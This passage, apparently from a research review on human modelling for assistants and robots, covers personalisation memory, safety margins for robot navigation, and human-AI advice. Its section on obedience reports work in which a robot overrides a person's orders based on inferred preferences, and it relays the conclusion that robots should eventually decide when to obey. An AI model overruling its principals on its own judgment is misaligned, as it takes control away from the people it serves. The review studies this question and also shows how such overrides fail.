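Many assistants now keep notes on their users, so they could carry what they learn from one task to the next. The difficulty is knowing how widely a request applies. A user who asks for a shorter email may like short emails, or short texts in general, or this one may be going to a busy client. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) trains a model to separate lasting preferences from one-off requests. It trains the model on feedback about three kinds of writing, including emails, and tests it on two others, product reviews and abstracts. A language model wrote the feedback, so the lasting preferences are probably clearer than a real user's would be.

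Personalisation gets worse when the subject changes. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a model to adapt to a user in a new domain from five examples, and reports that this cuts the loss in quality by 48 per cent, which leaves about half of the loss.

Systems also don't always use the preferences they remember. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. The systems could often state a preference correctly when asked, but then failed to apply it in a task where it mattered. The reverse mistake is to use a memory where it doesn't belong. For example, Ana's taste in food should affect the menu for her birthday, but not the wording of her job application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) uses test cases that pair a question about one part of the user's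 life with memories about another, most often a question about work with memories about the user's beliefs or love life.

Even a relevant preference can interfere with the task. *ProcessPrefBench* (2026) tests whether an assistant can learn how someone likes work to be done and apply it to a different task. Answers fit the user's preferences better when the assistant had access to the user's history from other tasks. But when the researchers condensed that history into a list of instructions, the share of answers that failed at the task rose from 15.2 to 18.9 per cent. The increase could be due to chance (p = .086), and the benchmark covers only two users. Giving the assistant the full history carried the same risk of invented facts, and no method reliably followed the user's preferences while keeping the facts right.

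## Acting safely when the human model may be wrong

A wrong human model may mean a few fewer soups in Overcooked, but it can do more damage elsewhere. A robot that predicts someone will walk straight ahead may hit them when they turn. If it overestimates what Ana can lift, it may leave her to carry a heavy pot without help. If it is certain that she wants onion soup, it may throw away the tomatoes she has just fetched.

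If such failures are rare, they barely affect an average score. Suppose one agent scores 200 in every game. Another scores 205 in 99 games out of 100, but in the remaining game it blocks a doorway and the pair scores nothing. The second agent has the higher average, 203, and a test of 60 games has a 55 per cent chance of missing the failure. Over a million games, the agent would block the doorway about 10,000 times. The score may also leave out the harm. In Overcooked, bumping into someone only wastes time, so the score would not reflect the injury that a similar collision could cause outside the game.

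### Testing the situations that averages miss

Knott and colleagues first tested their Overcooked agents with real people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed a huge number of games. They wrote unit tests instead. They listed unusual things that a partner might do or a kitchen might contain, and turned each into several starting positions where the right response is obvious. They then added more after watching the trained agents and playing with them.

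Some tests change only the kitchen, for example by leaving a finished soup on a counter. Others require the agent to respond suitably to its partner, for example by getting out of the way of a partner determined to deliver a soup. A third group requires memory, because the agent cannot tell from a single moment of play that its partner has stopped playing.

A hand-written planner scored 86 per cent on the tests of unusual kitchens, 95 per cent on the tests of partners and 75 per cent on the tests that require memory, so the tests are passable. The agents trained by reinforcement learning did worse on all three.

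Knott and colleagues compared these results with each agent's average reward alongside 20 partners it had not trained with, half clones and half planners. Agents trained with a single planner earned almost the same reward as agents trained with a single clone, but coped better with unusual kitchens. Training with a mixture of clones and planners raised the reward considerably over training with clones alone, but barely changed the test results. The reward probably rose because the mixture resembled the partners used to measure it.

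The researchers reused the list of situations from the five standard layouts in four new ones, but they had to set up each test again. They left out situations with several reasonable responses and stress that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust.

### A belief about how well the model fits

Tests cannot cover everything, so a robot also needs to detect, while it is working, when its human model no longer fits. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this with the Boltzmann model. It treats β, which usually stands for the person's reliability, as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person's behaviour. For example, someone may sensibly walk round a puddle, but their path looks random to a robot that cannot detect the puddle.

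The robot keeps a probability b for each of about ten values of β. Whenever the person moves, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = b(β) · P(u | x, β) / Σ_β′ b(β′) · P(u | x, β′)

Here x is the person's position and u is the movement they made.

Suppose the robot expects Ana to walk straight to the sink. A step forward has a value of 0, a step to either side −1, and a step back −2. To keep the sums short, β is either 3, meaning the model fits well, or 0.1, meaning it hardly fits at all. The probability of a step to the left is 4.5 per cent if β is 3 and 25 per cent if β is 0.1.

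The robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the model fits well. Ana then steps left to avoid some spilt coffee that the robot cannot see:

new b(3) = 0.9 × 0.045 / (0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.62

| | Belief that the model fits well | Next step straight on | Next step in another direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 84% | 16% |
| After one step to the left | 62% | 67% | 33% |
| After two steps to the left | 23% | 42% | 58% |

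The robot can make this adjustment without any information about the coffee. Its belief also drifts slowly back towards an even spread, so recent steps count for more than old ones. When Ana walks normally again, the predictions narrow.

The robot uses these probabilities to work out where Ana might be at each future moment. It rejects any route on which the chance of a collision exceeds 1 per cent at any moment, allowing for the furthest that wind or other disturbances could push the robot off course. As the predictions spread out, routes close to Ana fail this check, so the robot leaves her more room.

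The check somewhat underestimates a route's risk because it counts only the riskiest single moment. If a route crosses two paths that Ana might take, with a 0.9 per cent chance of a collision on each, the total risk is 1.8 per cent, but the robot still accepts the route. Fisac and colleagues rely on constant replanning to make up for this.

The experiment replayed 48 recorded walks by 16 people to three versions of a simulated four-rotor drone. One adapted how much it trusted its human model, one always trusted it, and one never did. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone kept further away from them than the other two did and still arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, the adaptive drone kept about as far from them as the others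 did but arrived several seconds sooner.

The recorded people could not react to the drone, and a flight near a real person was only a demonstration. The method also widens its prediction only after a person does something unexpected. If Ana's first unexpected step takes her into the drone's path, the wider prediction may come too late.

The method at least makes a poor human model less dangerous when a robot faces a new task. If Ana has goals in the new kitchen that the robot's model doesn't include, her movements will look random to the robot, and it will give her more space.

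### Five people in one room

The calculation was too slow for a fast robot among several people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) sped it up by simulating 8,192 possible futures at once on a graphics processor. Each simulation uses a goal and a value of β sampled from the robot's current belief. Predicting ten steps ahead for one person took 0.008 seconds, 300 times faster than a plain version of the same program.

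Lu and colleagues' robot patrolled a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres while up to five people walked between randomly chosen goals. At first it was too cautious, because the predictions for several people together filled most of the free space. They therefore excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone standing still. This freed up space, but the predictions no longer covered a standing person who suddenly set off at speed.

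The robot still had near misses, which the researchers attribute to errors in tracking people and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. People also adjusted their paths to the robot, which the model did not allow for.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) extends the idea to robots that use a learned model to predict how a situation will develop. The robot compares each prediction with what it then observes and becomes more cautious as the error grows.

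### Safety margins with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors, without assuming that people follow the Boltzmann model or any other. The designer takes K recorded encounters, finds the largest prediction error in each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If ε is the share of misses the designer will accept, the margin is the error at position

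(K + 1) · (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 encounters and ε at 10 per cent, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.8 metres, a circle of that radius around the predicted position has at least a 90 per cent chance of containing the person throughout a new encounter. The circle is larger when the predictor is poor. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses the same approach to predict regions for each joint of a person's body from camera images.

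The guarantee holds only if the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so it does not cover a move to a different kitchen. It is also an average over people, so a 90 per cent guarantee still holds if the circle works 95 per cent of the time for nine people in ten and only 45 per cent of the time for the tenth.

A robot can change the conditions by using the margin. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the recordings usually come from a robot that kept no extra distance. Once it does, the people or vehicles around it move differently, and the errors measured on those recordings may no longer be a good guide. The table shows their simulations of three vehicles that react to each other, with an accepted miss rate of 10 per cent.

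| Method | Vehicle outside the predicted region | Collisions | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Margin set once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Margin and predictor updated over four rounds | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, a margin set only once had the opposite effect, making the vehicle so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. Only 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside the region, when 15 per cent would have been acceptable.

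Updating the margin in rounds fixed both problems, but each round needs hundreds of new encounters, which would be expensive with people. Binny and Dixit's proof that the margin settles assumes that others respond only mildly when it changes. In the test with three vehicles, a version that updated the margin without retraining the predictor became unstable if it ran for too long.

Statistical confidence can be accurate in familiar conditions. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), ranges meant to contain 90 and 95 per cent of people's movements contained almost exactly those shares. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends checking confidence against observed accuracy, because a safety margin can mislead when human motion is uncertain.

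### Following orders or acting on an inferred goal

A robot can stay away from a person when it is unsure where they are walking. This simple fallback doesn't work for an agent that is unsure what the person wants, because an agent that keeps away is not much help.

Treating everyone alike can be worse. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, proved that an agent with one fixed policy for all users can do arbitrarily badly with some of them. They also put a limit on what an agent loses if it estimates the user's type slightly wrongly and plays the best response to that estimate:

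loss ≤ ε · α · r / (1 − γ) + I · √(2κε) · r / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the error in the estimate, r is the largest reward per step, and γ is the weight on future rewards. α and κ measure how sharply the rewards and the user's behaviour change with the user's type. The quantity I, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the user's actions affect what happens next.

The limit is reassuring only when the user has little influence. Suppose γ is 0.99 and r, I and κ are all 1, so the agent can earn at most 100. With an error of 0.01, the second term alone is about 1,400. To bring that term below 10, the error would have to be less than one in two million.

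Another option is to do what the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to obey. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot knows only the orders.

Suppose Ana orders onion soup on 80 days out of 100 and tomato soup on the other 20. If she always wants onion but sometimes presses the wrong button, an obedient robot serves the right soup 80 per cent of the time, while a robot that has learned her taste can ignore the mistakes and be right every day. But the same orders could also arise because she chooses tomato when a friend who cannot eat onions comes to lunch, and the robot's model of her does not include guests. In that case the obedient robot is right every day, and the robot that overrules her is wrong on 20 days.

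Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot has a correct human model, the best policy of acting on inferred preferences does at least as well on average as obeying every order. It does better unless the person always gives the best order. The less reliable the person, the larger the robot's eventual advantage over an obedient one, although it learns more slowly because more of the orders are mistaken.

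Their simulations show which errors in the human model matter. Each action has ten features, and the person's preferences are weights on those features. One kind of robot picks the weights under which the orders it has seen are most probable. If this robot misjudges how reliable the person is, its estimates of the weights all grow or shrink by the same factor, so its ranking of the actions and its behaviour stay the same.

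Missing features are more serious, because a robot that lacks some of the features the person cares about disobeys too often and can earn less than if it had followed orders. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient at first, but it still reaches the maximum gain in the end. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

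Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any set of preferences would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail the check, the robot keeps obeying orders. In simulation, it did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

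However, this check would not help Ana. Each of her orders makes sense by itself as a preference for that soup, so the robot would pass the check and overrule her when her friend came to lunch.

Obedience can also be dangerous. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. It should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience while their human models are unreliable.

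### Holding back and asking

An agent can sometimes withhold help without doing much harm. *When to Act* (2026) studies an assistive device that predicts which movement a person intends and helps only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise the device just follows the person's movement. A higher threshold means it helps less often but is right more often when it does. The researchers prefer to miss some chances to help, because a push in the wrong direction could make the person lose their balance.

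The agent could also ask. If p is the probability that it has understood the person correctly, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · cost of a mistake > cost of the interruption

Suppose ruining a soup loses 20 points and asking a question takes up time worth 2 points. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of Ana's wishes would lose 1 point on average by going ahead, so it should not ask. At 80 per cent, it would lose 4 points on average, so it should ask. But if its human model gives a probability of 95 per cent when the true figure is 80, the agent will go ahead when it should ask. Asking therefore protects against a wrong human model only if the agent's confidence is roughly accurate.

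If the agent interrupts Ana to ask about every onion, its help may no longer be worthwhile, and she may start saying yes without listening. Some answers stay useful for longer than others. The answer to "Which pot are you going to?" helps for a few seconds, while the answer to "Can you lift this?" may prevent a mistake in every later task. A question about a lasting ability or preference can therefore justify a longer interruption, especially at the start of a new task.

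### Advice that repeats what a person knows

An assistant that leaves the decision to the person can still do harm. For example, a radiologist and an AI may notice the same shadow on an X-ray. If the radiologist treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence, the shadow counts twice and may outweigh signs that only the radiologist has seen.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse this mistake mathematically. A worker has to choose between two answers, and evidence is positive if it favours one and negative if it favours the other. A worker who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of

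own evidence + trust × the AI's evidence

Advice can lower this worker's accuracy when the worker already has more than a fraction 1 − trust/2 of the AI's evidence. That threshold is 50 per cent for a worker with full trust (a value of 1) and 75 per cent for one with half that trust.

The AI also has to be fairly weak to do harm. At 90 per cent overlap, a worker with full trust does worse with the AI than without it if the AI has less than 80 per cent as much evidence as they do. With half the trust, the threshold falls to 60 per cent. Some distrust therefore protects the worker from a weak AI, but it also leads them to make too little use of good advice from a strong one.

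The formulas imply that the loss is small. A person with full trust who is right 84.1 per cent of the time alone would be right 82.7 per cent of the time with an AI whose only evidence is a third of what the person already has. This is close to the largest possible loss compared with working alone, unless the person trusts the AI too much.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra information cannot make people worse off on average if they combine it correctly with what they already know, since they could always ignore it. Harm comes from misjudging how much of the AI's advice is new.

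*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release on WebWire dated 30 November 2026, opens by warning that this misunderstanding can hurt a team's performance. That warning comes from the mathematics, but in the data that Kong and colleagues analysed, AI advice helped a great deal.

In those data, 315 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent. They gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and the estimated overlap was 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama. With so little trust, the formula predicts harm only when the overlap is above about 86 per cent, so the warning could not be tested on these data.

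GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time, while workers using it were right 85.1 per cent of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled disagreements between the worker and the AI using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. The rule raised the team's accuracy with GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points but lowered it with Llama by 1.4. The workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

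The overlap also varied by subject, from about 20 per cent in mathematics to 4 per cent in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so the right amount of trust in one subject may be wrong in another. Kong and colleagues suggest training assistants to supply what people lack. Such an assistant would need a human model that includes what the person already knows, and would have to update it when the subject changes.
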